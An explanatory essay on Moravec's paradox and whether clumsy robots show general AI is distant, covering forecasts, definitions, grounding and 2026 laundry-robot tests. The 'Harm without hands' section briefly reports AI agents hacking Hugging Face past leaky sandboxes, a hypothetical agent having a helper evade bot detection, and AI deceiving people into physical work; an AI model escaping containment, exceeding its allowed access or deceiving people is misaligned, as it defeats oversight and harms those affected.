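# Moravec's paradox as an argument that general AI is far away

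## What did Moravec observe, and what did he conclude from it?

Moravec's paradox is the observation that much of what people find hard is easy for computers, while perception and movement, which people find easy, are hard for them. Hans Moravec, a Carnegie Mellon roboticist, made the observation in a 1988 book. He began the book with his belief that "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years", as quoted in a Kirkus review at the time. Unlike Moravec, many people now take comfort from the paradox, reasoning that general AI must be far away because robots still can't fold laundry. General AI (AGI) means AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work, and definitions differ on whether physical skill counts as well.

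### The remark and its setting

In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) wrote that it is "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He knew this from his own work, having spent much of the 1970s at Stanford trying to get a cart with a television camera to cross a room.

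Moravec (1984) recalled in *Robots That Rove* that early AI programs played games, proved theorems and solved narrow problems nearly as well as people, almost on the first try. Around 1965 researchers began to connect cameras and mechanical arms to their computers, and the easy successes stopped. A good camera picture is a grid of about a million numbers, each giving the shade of one point, and a program has to work out from those numbers alone where a teacup ends and the table begins. The first programs avoided this problem by looking only at bright blocks on a dark table, and even then they needed luck to grasp one. Shakey, a wheeled robot built around 1970 by the Californian research institute SRI, took about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a room with clean walls and a few large, plain shapes. Moravec's own robot, the Stanford Cart, moved a metre at a time and needed about fifteen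 minutes of computing before each move. It took five hours to cross a large room, which was as long as its batteries lasted.

Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, compared the reasoning programs of that period to college freshmen, but said the robots were much worse than a six-month-old baby. The gap remained twenty years later. Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's hundred best chess players, but someone had to type in the moves. A robot that could find and move the pieces on an ordinary board was still complicated and unreliable.

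Other researchers made similar observations. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". In an essay, *Why People Think Computers Can't*, he complained that people admire Beethoven and Einstein but forget how little they know about ordinary thinking. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later wrote in *Flesh and Machines* (2002) that early AI researchers took intelligence to be whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess or symbolic integration. They left out what a four-year-old does effortlessly, such as telling a coffee cup from a chair. In the 1980s, Brooks responded by building robots that sensed and acted but had no reasoning component. The psychologist Steven Pinker summarized the idea in *The Language Instinct* (1994) as "the hard problems are easy and the easy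 problems are hard". It is unclear who first called this "Moravec's paradox".

### Why the easy things are hard

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had to see and move to survive for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had a long time to improve the machinery for it, which takes up large parts of the human brain. This machinery runs without conscious effort, and because nearly everyone has it, as do most animals, people don't think of it as an achievement. Abstract thought is, in Moravec's phrase, "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Evolution has had little time to refine it, so people do it slowly and badly, but before computers they had nothing better to compare themselves with.

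If that is right, how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it takes. Moravec's favourite example was arithmetic. William Shanks spent several years in the nineteenth century working out 707 digits of pi by hand, and every digit after the 527th was wrong; in 1989 a computer produced more than a billion. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) suggested that such work tires people because a clerk adding a column of figures uses a tiny part of the mind and has to suppress the rest, including the noise down the hall and worries about the family, while a calculator has nothing to suppress. In 1991 he roughly estimated that an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense.

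Critics have since questioned whether a skill's evolutionary age predicts much about machines. Even if correct, Moravec's explanation is about why people misjudge difficulty. It gives no reason to think that machines could never acquire the older skills, or would need hundreds of millions of years to do so.

Moravec also held a stronger view, which gives more support to the claim that general AI is far away. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", and believed it works only because of the older, mostly unconscious sensorimotor knowledge beneath it (sensorimotor skills are seeing, touching, balancing, grasping and moving, and coordinating these). The idea goes back to his doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980), where he pointed out that most molluscs are slow, nearly blind shellfish, while their relatives the octopus and squid,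 which took to moving about, have good eyes and large brains. Vertebrates evolved these traits separately. He inferred that a mobile life pushes a creature towards general-purpose intelligence, and that mobile robots were therefore on the direct path to a machine equal to a human. He thus saw embodiment, having a body that senses and acts in the physical world, as the way to get to general AI.

### The retina calculation

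Moravec used the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, to estimate how far behind the machines were. Biologists understood the retina unusually well, and robot-vision programs already did a similar job, so he could compare the two directly.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, laid out the sum. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports on one patch of the image, signalling an edge or a movement there, and the retina handles about ten such images a second. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to make one detection of this kind. Moravec's unit was the MIPS, a million instructions per second:

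- Retina: 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- Brain: about 100,000 times the size of the retina, so 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS.

Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain rose from 10 trillion instructions per second in the 1980s to 100 trillion. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he explained that he had first scaled up from retina to brain by counting neurons, and later switched to volume because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

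Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the chess work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of the brain estimate. The estimate fits this result if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since Moravec had no independent way of knowing that the right fraction was a thirtieth rather than a third or a thousandth.

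The failures of the early robots look unsurprising when set against 100 million MIPS. From 1960 to 1990, AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS, a thousandth of the power needed to match a single retina, even though computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful. AI programs didn't benefit because the budget for each machine shrank about as fast as computing got cheaper. According to Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, AI laboratories had ten-million-dollar machines in the mid-1960s but only ten-thousand-dollar workstations by the late 1980s. One MIPS was enough for a respectable theorem prover but hopelessly inadequate for vision. After 1990 the power available to each program began to double every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and robots started to drive across country and find their own way down office corridors.

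Moravec concluded that perception had been hard for machines mainly because they lacked computing power, and that this lack was temporary. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

Some critics questioned Moravec's inference from faster hardware to intelligence. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory and supervised Moravec's doctorate, thought the field lacked ideas. McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence"*, doubted that the ideas then current would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times faster, and suspected that existing computers would be enough if programmed well. But he accepted that the shortest path might include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, also objected that Moravec's examples of progress keeping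 pace with hardware, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they needed so much computing. Those researchers had chosen areas where they thought the main shortage was knowledge, which faster chips don't obviously supply. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both computing and knowledge. He granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines, but thought that computing power was what limited progress for the time being.

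The brain estimate was also shaky, and Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called it a "risky extrapolation". Anders Sandberg, another contributor to the 1998 commentary, objected that the retina is flat and highly specialised, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He counted signals between groups of cortical neurons and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. A hundredfold error shifts the date by only about seven years if computing power doubles every year, or about thirteen if it doubles every two years. McCarthy's worry was a much bigger problem for Moravec's dates, because nobody knows how to predict when a missing idea will be found.

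### The flood

The 1998 paper also describes a landscape of human abilities, which is probably what Moravec is best known for after the paradox itself. Height represents how good people are at something. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the high peaks. Computing power is slowly rising water. It had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier, putting human calculators and record clerks out of work, and by 1998 it had reached the foothills.

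Moravec compared advancing computer performance to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. He wrote that people feel safe on the peaks, but "at the present rate, those too will be submerged within another half ...", and he recommended building arks.

Moravec's picture captures the whole paradox by putting the skills robots are worst at on the highest ground, but it doesn't show how fast the water, which represents machine ability, is rising. Much mental work lies lower down, so a machine could be very capable at mathematics or chess long before it was any good at picking up a cup.

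### The dates he gave

For most of his career, Moravec forecast both when affordable hardware would be powerful enough for machines to match people and when machines would actually do so. His earliest forecasts were the boldest. In the preface to *Robot* (1998), he recalled arguing in a 1978 magazine article that a crash programme to wire together millions of microprocessors might reach humanlike performance in as little as ten years. The programme would have cost billions of dollars, and he admitted in the preface that it was implausible to expect anyone to pay. He later tied his forecasts to the falling price of ordinary computers.

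| Text | What Moravec expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| *Mind Children* (1988) | Humanlike performance from a personal computer | about 2028 |
| *Mind Children* (1988) | Robots with human intelligence in common use | about 2038 |
| *The Universal Robot* (1991) | Reasoning robots with most human abilities | 2030–2040 |
| *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) | Cheap hardware equal to the brain | 2020s |
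| *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) | The last peaks under water | about 2048 |
| *Robot* (1998) | Human-level machines, then machines that surpass people | 2040, then 2050 |
| *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) | Humanlike computing power in a personal computer | about 2030 |
| *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) | 100 trillion operations per second for $1,000 | about 2030 |

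Moravec's forecast slipped by a decade. In 1988 he put humanlike performance forty years away, and in the preface to *Robot*, in 1998, he still put it forty years away. He also conceded there that the household robots he had hoped for had not arrived. The first companies to sell mobile robots had found few customers and fizzled. He guessed that his timetable was "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run". But he still expected humanlike performance far sooner than the "few centuries" that, he reported, many long-serving AI researchers thought more believable.

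Moravec's timetable assumed four generations of general-purpose robot, about a decade apart, with the computing power of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally a human. The first, at 5,000 MIPS, was due around 2010 and would do simple chores by following its program rigidly. The second would learn from reward and punishment, and the third would rehearse tasks in a simulation of its surroundings before trying them. Only the fourth would reason, using a conventional reasoning program added to a robot that could already see, move and imagine. In *Mind Children*, he expected that a robot built half a century later would have reasoning "astonishingly better than a human's", but perception and movement only comparable to ours.

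Moravec did not think reasoning programs would reach general AI on their own. In 2000 he still expected them to lack common sense for decades, and he bet on the perception route, which was then less favored. Someone who shares his doubt about reasoning programs, and who thinks robots have improved too slowly, has a reason to expect a longer wait than he did. The paradox alone doesn't support that conclusion, which also requires believing that general AI has to be reached through robots with bodies.

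## Why would clumsy robots mean that general AI is far away?

The reassurance usually comes as a quip, something like "wake me when a robot can fold my laundry". The quip skips most of the reasoning, since a robot's trouble with a shirt isn't in itself evidence about AI that writes software. To get from one to the other, someone has to believe three things:

1. Robots still fail at simple physical tasks.
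2. What is hard for machines now will stay hard for a long time.
3. General AI needs those abilities.

If all three are true, general AI is far away. People often add a further conclusion, that there is no need to worry yet.

The argument needs every premise. Without the second, robots might stop failing next year, and without the third, their failures would matter only for robotics. Moravec accepted the first premise and something close to the third, but he rejected the second because he expected faster computers to fix the failures.

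### The careful versions

Yann LeCun has given the best-known careful version of this argument. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start AMI Labs. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he cited Moravec's paradox and updated it. He said that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can pass the bar exam, but no AI can learn to drive in 20 hours like a 17-year-old, or clear the table and fill the dishwasher at the first attempt like a ten-year-old. A robot that learned to fold shirts from thousands of hours of demonstrations would be enough to answer the quip, but not LeCun's argument, which is about how slowly machines learn.

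LeCun often makes the same point by comparing AI with animals. He told an audience at Columbia that existing systems understand the world less well than a house cat (Currin, 2024, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). In January 2026 he said that none of the companies building humanoid robots "has any idea how to make those robots smart enough to be useful" (quoted in Stellar Moments, 2026, *Yann LeCun*).

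In a conversation published in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun said there was "no question" that machines would eventually match people in all domains, but he thought this would take a few conceptual breakthroughs. He was blunter in a 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, where he said that "just scaling up LLMs" will not reach human-level AI.

LeCun put human-level AI at least five years away in both 2023 and 2026. DailyAI's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun argues that AGI is far from imminent* (2023) reported that in December 2023 he expected it "clearly not in the next 5 years", which ruled out anything before the end of 2028. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reported that in April 2026 he said that "at the very best" people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path,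 which rules out human-level AI before spring 2031. More than two years of rapid progress in LLMs did not bring his forecast any closer, which is consistent with thinking that LLMs are the wrong approach.

Someone can agree with much of LeCun's diagnosis and still expect AGI sooner. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also thinks that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs, but Fortune (2026) reported that he gave it a 50% chance within the decade. The two men disagree mainly about how long new breakthroughs will take, and the clumsiness of robots won't settle that. Both also have money at stake, since AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to pursue LeCun's alternative and Google sells LLMs.

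Rodney Brooks expects a much longer wait. *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, his essay from about 2020, compares AI to aircraft and human-level intelligence to the Moon. Aircraft changed the world and kept getting better, but nobody will reach the Moon by improving a winged aircraft, because that takes a rocket. He thought that a hundred years of improvements to the basic architecture of current AI would not be enough, and wrote that in surveys he usually predicts a wait ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic expert. He has since argued that present methods won't teach humanoid robots dexterity either. Brooks admitted that he held his belief before he found the analogy. The analogy explains his view well but gives it little support, because people disagree about whether deep learning is more like a winged aircraft or an early rocket. He also wrote that nobody knows how long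 the missing invention will take, which fits poorly with his confidence that it will take very long.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, used the paradox more cautiously in her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*. She blamed four fallacies for AI researchers' repeated overoptimistic forecasts. One is the belief that tasks easy for people are easy for machines and tasks hard for people are hard for machines, which Moravec's paradox contradicts. Another is the belief that intelligence depends only on the brain, not the body. The other two are treating success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence, and describing programs with words such as "understand", which assume abilities the programs may not have.

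Mitchell's argument is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts that general AI will arrive soon, but a weaker reason to predict that it is far away. If people misjudge which tasks are hard for machines, they may also be wrong that the remaining tasks will take decades. The paradox therefore supports premise 2 less than it seems to.

### Definitions with and without hands

Whether general AI needs physical skill depends partly on what the term means. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, defined it as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. They score AI systems from 0% to 100% with the kinds of tests psychologists give people, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human abilities. The model's 16 broad abilities include touch, the sense of one's own movement, and physical coordination and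 speed. But *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which compares the two schemes, describes the ten domains of the AGI score as digital, non-physical intelligence, so an AI without a body could score 100%.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has a weaker and a stronger question about general AI, and only the stronger one includes robotics. According to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the stronger question requires a system that can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using suitable robotic equipment, though a single demonstration is enough. Other requirements include getting through a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, and averaging at least 90% on a wide-ranging set of exam questions.

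Other definitions of general AI differ on whether it requires physical skills. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) surveys several, including a kitchen test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

| Definition or test | Does it require physical skill? |
|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: the mental abilities of a well-educated adult | No |
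| Hassabis: almost any cognitive task that people can do | Apparently not |
| OpenAI: outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Depends how much of that work is physical |
| Metaculus, weaker question | No |
| Metaculus, stronger question | Yes, assembling a model car once |
| Wozniak: making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen | Yes |

In a 2026 listing, Metaculus users expected the weaker kind of general AI in September 2027 (range September 2026 to November 2029) and the stronger kind, which also requires a robot, in November 2030 (range March 2028 to October 2036). The robot accounts for only part of that three-year gap, since some of it must come from the stronger question's other conditions. The stronger forecast had also been September 2032 in March 2026, and moved almost two years closer within months. So even people who insist on physical skill can expect general AI fairly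 soon, if they think a robot will manage the model car.

A paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, contains an argument that weakens premise 3. They use Moravec's evolutionary explanation to argue that people aren't general either, only specialised for survival. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is much weaker than a chess program. On this view, handling cups and shirts deftly is one of the human specialities, and an AI could lack it while surpassing people at many other things. Goldfeder and colleagues would rather drop the term AGI and measure how fast a system learns new tasks.

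The choice of definition also matters less than it seems. An AI that could do every desk job but not fold a shirt would fail the stronger Metaculus test, but it could still replace the people who do those jobs.

### Understanding without a body

Another defence of premise 3 is that understanding itself needs a body. If so, an AI confined to computers could never do all mental work, whatever the definition of general AI.

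The main argument rests on the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out in 1990. A dictionary explains words with other words, so someone who knew none of the language could look up definitions forever without learning what a horse is. Children avoid this problem because they see horses, grasp cups and fall over. An LLM trained only on text seems to be in the same position as the person with only a dictionary. Moravec's belief that reasoning rests on older sensorimotor knowledge fits this argument, as does Brooks's work on robots that learn from contact with the real world.

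Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, agree that symbols need a consistent connection to something outside themselves, which they call grounding, but deny that this something has to be physical. They define intelligence as four abilities and ask what each one requires. Prediction doesn't even need grounding, since LLMs already predict text extremely well from its statistics. Motivation needs a way to rank some situations above others, which a goal in a digital environment can provide. Understanding causes requires an agent to act and see what changes, which it can do wherever the rules are consistent. The fourth ability is learning from experience, which programs have already used to become superhuman at chess and Go without a physical body.

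They illustrate this with an imaginary LLM agent that runs on a server, keeps notes in files, writes its own tools and uses the internet. A human helper carries out its direct instructions, such as getting past a website's bot detection, but contributes no ideas. If told to make a certain amount of money by a deadline, the agent could sell code fixes and small programs, see which earned most, and do more of that. The agent arguably relies on the helper's body, but the helper's job in the example is mostly paperwork, and real companies divide labour the same way.

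The argument depends heavily on the definition of intelligence. Ma and Narayanan grant that physical intuition may require a body, but reply that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. Anyone who thinks that knowing how cups behave is part of being intelligent will reject that reply. They also concede that AI will probably arise first in embodied form, because a rich and consistent simulated world is hard to build. This concession supports the claim that general AI is far away, since that claim is about timing. But they seem to concede too much. A digital environment can be useful without imitating the physical world. For example, an agent that writes a program and sees it crash learns something about a real system that nobody had to simulate.

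LeCun doesn't claim that intelligence needs a body. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it needs grounding in some reality, but that this reality "could be simulated".

### Is clumsiness a symptom?

LeCun makes a more modest claim than the one about bodies, and it is harder to answer. He thinks robots are clumsy because their AI lacks a world model, which predicts what an action will do. A ten-year-old can fill a dishwasher without practice because she can imagine where the plates will go. If AI can't do this, it should also struggle with other kinds of planning, though the problem is easiest to see in robots.

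Text can't fill the gap, in LeCun's view, partly because there is too little of it. He gave the Lex Fridman Podcast a rough calculation:

- LLM: 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) × 2 bytes = 20 trillion bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read.
- Four-year-old: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes a second through the optic nerve = roughly 1,000 trillion bytes.

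The child has taken in about 50 times as much data, all before learning to read. Fridman objected that language is highly compressed, so a byte of text may hold far more knowledge than a byte of vision. LeCun answered that most human knowledge comes from dealing with the physical world and is never put into words. His answer has some merit, but the calculation is poor evidence for it. LeCun himself argues that a good world model should discard details such as the texture of a carpet, because they are unpredictable and useless for planning, and most of the child's 1,000 trillion bytes are details of that sort. Children born blind miss nearly all of this data and still grow up to be generally intelligent.

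His second argument is that the way LLMs are trained doesn't carry over well to video. An LLM can't predict the next word with certainty, but it can give a probability to every word in its vocabulary, because the vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun reports that he and his colleagues tried for years to train systems by having them predict the missing parts of images and videos, and mostly failed. His alternative, JEPA, turns the video into a simpler abstract description and then predicts only that description. To plan, a system would use such a model to predict the results of different actions and pick the action with the best result.

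The best reply is that a world model doesn't have to be about the physical world. LeCun defines one using only a state, an action and the state that follows, and in the conversation with Manyika he applied the definition to medical treatment and industrial processes as well as robots. By that definition, an agent that can predict what a change to a program will do has a world model of software, even if it can't predict what happens to a dropped plate. Ma and Narayanan similarly say that an agent can reach its goals in a digital environment without physical intuition. So failing at the dishwasher is good evidence that an AI lacks a physical model, but much weaker evidence about its ability in law or programming, which one can test directly.

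LeCun also limits his criticism to what he calls a "pure LLM", which produces one word after another without searching for a better answer. He accepts that newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them. He considers this a primitive kind of search, and he may be right. But then his objection is that current systems plan inefficiently, which is a weaker reason to expect a long wait than an inability to plan at all.

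Even if the missing physical model is essential, the argument still needs premise 2, and LeCun's own research counts against that premise. His former team at Meta trained a JEPA system called V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of internet video. According to the abstract, reproduced on Language Log, the team then adapted it for planning with less than 62 hours of robot video. It could then pick up and put down objects with robot arms in two laboratories, without any training data from those robots. Its prediction error also jumped when the researchers showed it impossible events, such as a ball vanishing in mid-air. At Davos, LeCun called it the first model he had seen with "some level of common sense", according to Stellar Moments. Picking up and placing objects is much simpler than clearing a dinner table, but LeCun is raising a billion dollars to build a world model, so it is hard for him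 to cite the lack of one as a lasting obstacle.

### Harm without hands

The added conclusion that there is no need to worry yet only follows if AI can't do serious harm until it is general or has robots. Events in 2026 count against this assumption. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported a string of incidents with rogue AI agents. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without robots and without a person directing them.

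LeCun isn't worried by incidents of this kind, which he considers "totally preventable". He told Forlini that the agents did exactly what people had asked, and he blamed the "leaky" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain the agents. He may well be right that better sandboxes would have kept them in, but then safety depends on how carefully companies build sandboxes, not on the state of robotics.

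The lack of a world model isn't very reassuring either. LeCun told his audience at Brown University that almost no AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous". If agents do lack this ability, that is a reason to expect accidents from the ones already in use.

A shortage of capable robots would still limit what AI could do. Griffin reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ explains why today’s artificial intelligence ‘sucks’* that LeCun, then at Meta, gave the example of a rocket engine. Someone with the blueprint still needs fifty experienced engineers, and they will blow up ten engines before one works. Weapons that need a laboratory or a factory are similar, so instructions from an AI are not enough to build them. The need for skilled people offers less protection against groups that already have the engineers.

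AI also depends on people to run power stations, make chips and repair data centres. An AI that got rid of everyone would soon lose its electricity, unless robots could take over the work. An AI could hire or deceive people into doing physical work for it, but they might refuse or notice the deception. Clumsy robots would also slow ordinary economic change, because plumbing and nursing would still need people, and many scientific experiments would go no faster than laboratory staff could work.

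This limit could weaken quickly once robots become competent, though not as quickly as software spreads, because companies have to build each robot rather than copy it in minutes. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that pace they would make about 16 million in 2030, although growth that fast rarely lasts five years. Capable humanoids could also help assemble more robots and build the factories for them, but Epoch AI expects this to matter only after a large number are already at work.

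## Can robots fold laundry now?

Robots can now fold most everyday clothes. A home robot from the American startup Sunday folded 778 of 785 garments in homes that were new to it, according to the company's *ACT-2 Preview* (July 2026). Laundry is therefore now a poor example for the argument's first premise, that robots still fail at simple physical tasks. Most other household chores are better examples, because robots still do them unreliably.

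### Why cloth is hard

A welding robot in a car factory can repeat one movement thousands of times because each part arrives in the same position with the same shape. A robot folding laundry gains little by repeating what worked last time, because a shirt rarely lands the same way twice and cloth changes shape as soon as the robot touches it. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains that a towel has no fixed geometry to memorise and no single correct place to grasp. A crumpled shirt also hides much of itself, so a camera may not show that one sleeve is inside out or trapped under a pair of trousers.

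Folding is the easier part. In 2010, Jeremy Maitin-Shepard, a doctoral student at Berkeley, said that standard factory techniques could already fold a towel from a known starting position (Ness, 2010, *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels*). Robots got stuck on the step before, picking a towel out of a heap and getting it into a known position.

Maitin-Shepard and his colleagues solved that step for towels. Their robot lifted a towel, turned it slowly in front of two cameras until it found two neighbouring corners, and then folded it on a table. It succeeded with all 50 of the unfamiliar towels they gave it. Each towel took 20 minutes, which the team later cut to a minute and a half, according to WGBH's *robots are really bad at folding towels* (2015). The robot could still fail on a bundled-up sock.

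Clothes took longer to master. In *SpeedFolding* (2022), Avigal, Berscheid and colleagues trained a two-armed robot on 4,300 examples of actions such as flinging a garment open or dragging it to smooth the wrinkles. The robot folded crumpled garments in under two minutes on average and succeeded 93% of the time, while earlier systems had managed only three to six folds an hour. That was a useful speed, but the robot worked only in a laboratory, at a clear, flat table under an overhead camera, with clothes that stood out from the background.

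Two companies tried to sell folding machines before the technology was ready. The Japanese company Seven Dreamers showed its Laundroid in 2015. The machine took three to ten minutes per garment and was to cost about $16,000. The company went bankrupt in 2019. The Californian company FoldiMate advertised a machine that could fold a full load of laundry in four minutes, but the owner first had to clip each garment onto it, which was the hardest step for robots. FoldiMate took thousands of pre-orders but never brought the household machine to market.

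### Sunday's test

An AI model called ACT-2 controls Sunday's robot, Memo, which has two arms and moves on wheels. For the July test, Sunday used rooms, beds and clothes that the model had not trained on, and made no adjustments for individual homes. The clothes ranged from XXS to 8XL and started crumpled in baskets or piles. An attempt counted as a success if the robot folded the garment and stacked it without help, however many tries it took.

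The overall success rate across nine types of garment was 99.1%. The seven failures were three of 312 T-shirts, two of 54 pairs of leggings, one of 85 pairs of trousers and one of 19 blouses. The median successful fold took 2 minutes 13 seconds, slightly slower than SpeedFolding's average in 2022, so progress since then has been in reliability and in coping with new places rather than in speed.

Most of the folds were also neat. Graders started each fold at five stars and took off a star for each kind of flaw, such as edges more than two inches out of line. Nearly three-quarters of the folds kept all five stars. Sunday set these rules before the test and has posted video of every attempt online.

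The test left out socks, bras and underwear because people usually pair or sort them instead of folding them. That is a fair way to define folding, but someone still has to pair or sort those items.

Even 99.1% leaves a fair number of loads with something to fix. For a load of 15 garments:

- Chance that the robot folds any one garment: 0.991.
- Chance that it folds all 15: 0.991 multiplied by itself 15 times, or about 0.87.
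- Chance of at least one failure: 1 − 0.87 = 0.13, or roughly one load in eight.

This assumes that failures are independent. If they cluster, for example because one family owns a lot of leggings, fewer loads will contain a failure but some will contain several. Either way, a failure usually means that somebody has to fold one shirt by hand.

### The effect of pretraining

The more informative result is about why the robot works in new homes. Sunday pretrained ACT-2 on a large and varied collection of recordings of people, made with the company's own sensor-equipped devices. It then post-trained the model on a much smaller amount of data gathered on the company's premises. Sunday repeated the same post-training with different amounts of pretraining and compared the results in familiar and unfamiliar settings.

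| Share of pretraining data used | Success in familiar settings | Success in new settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Each percentage comes from 50 attempts, so the last increase in new settings, from 96% to 100%, is a difference of two garments and could be luck. The jump from 14% to 90%, which came from roughly the first eighth of the data, is too large to be luck.

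A robot with no pretraining could fold clothes nearly perfectly in a room it knew. It struggled in unfamiliar rooms, but more varied data fixed most of that problem. At least for this one skill, this counts against premise 2, that what is hard for machines now will stay hard for a long time. Data quality also mattered. In another comparison, a carefully chosen eighth of the data gave a success rate of 76%, compared with 44% for a random eighth.

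The same table shows how an unfaked demonstration video can mislead. The robot that succeeds 14% of the time in new places would look almost as good as the finished product if it were filmed in its own laboratory.

### In homes and laundries

Memo then spent several weeks of the autumn in the homes of 20 families from the company's waiting list. It handled 1,860 garments in 121 laundry-folding sessions, according to 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*. It worked without remote control for 99.8% of the time it spent on the task. When people did step in, they took less than three minutes on average.

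The 99.8% is the share of time Memo worked without remote control, not its success rate. A robot can fold a shirt badly, or give up on it, without anyone taking control. The figure does rule out the common suspicion that a hidden worker is doing most of a home robot's job. At its July pace, Memo would have taken about 70 hours to fold 1,860 garments, and 0.2% of that is eight or nine minutes of remote control across all 20 homes.

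Commercial laundries have an easier version of the problem, since their towels are nearly identical. In December, DeGeurin (2026) reported in *Robots are finally folding towels* that the French startup Gobano had run a robot for an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry. The robot pulled white towels from a heap and folded them with a 99.5% success rate, at 68% of a person's pace. At that pace, it does about 12 hours of human work in a shift, more than one employee does in a day. Another company, Dyna Robotics, had already folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, according to *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026).

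The products that households can order are harder to judge. Morgan (2026) reported in *Forget the LG CLOiD* that Weave Robotics was taking pre-orders in July for Isaac 1, an $8,000 home robot. By December, DeGeurin listed robots from Weave and LG as on sale but still meant for early adopters. 1X's Neo attempts laundry and other chores while a person in a virtual-reality headset controls it. Neo may still be useful to its owner, but a chore done under human control is no evidence that the robot's AI can do it.

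### Videos, hands and touch

Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, advised readers in September to ignore demo videos. A filmed success may have followed 99 failures, someone may have arranged the room to avoid whatever the robot can't handle, and editing can hide how slow the robot is. He also pointed out that the public has no robot equivalent of ChatGPT to try.

His advice is sound for most of what robot makers publish. The makers of a robot called Taku, for example, say it can load washers, fold towels, chop vegetables and stock shelves (ABC News, *Meet Taku*, 2026). A buyer can learn very little from such a list without success rates in unfamiliar places. But the objection doesn't apply to the July laundry test, which counted every attempt, including the failures.

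Newman's points about hands are harder to answer. A human hand can bend in roughly two dozen independent ways and has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands are as flexible, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but those sensors don't survive heavy use. No robot hand yet combines the flexibility, sensitivity, strength and durability of a human one.

Many companies hoped to teach humanoid robots by showing them videos of people using their hands. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks objected that people rely heavily on touch when they handle things, and that video doesn't record what the fingers feel. He thought researchers would first have to learn how to collect and use touch data, as they had already learned to do with images and speech.

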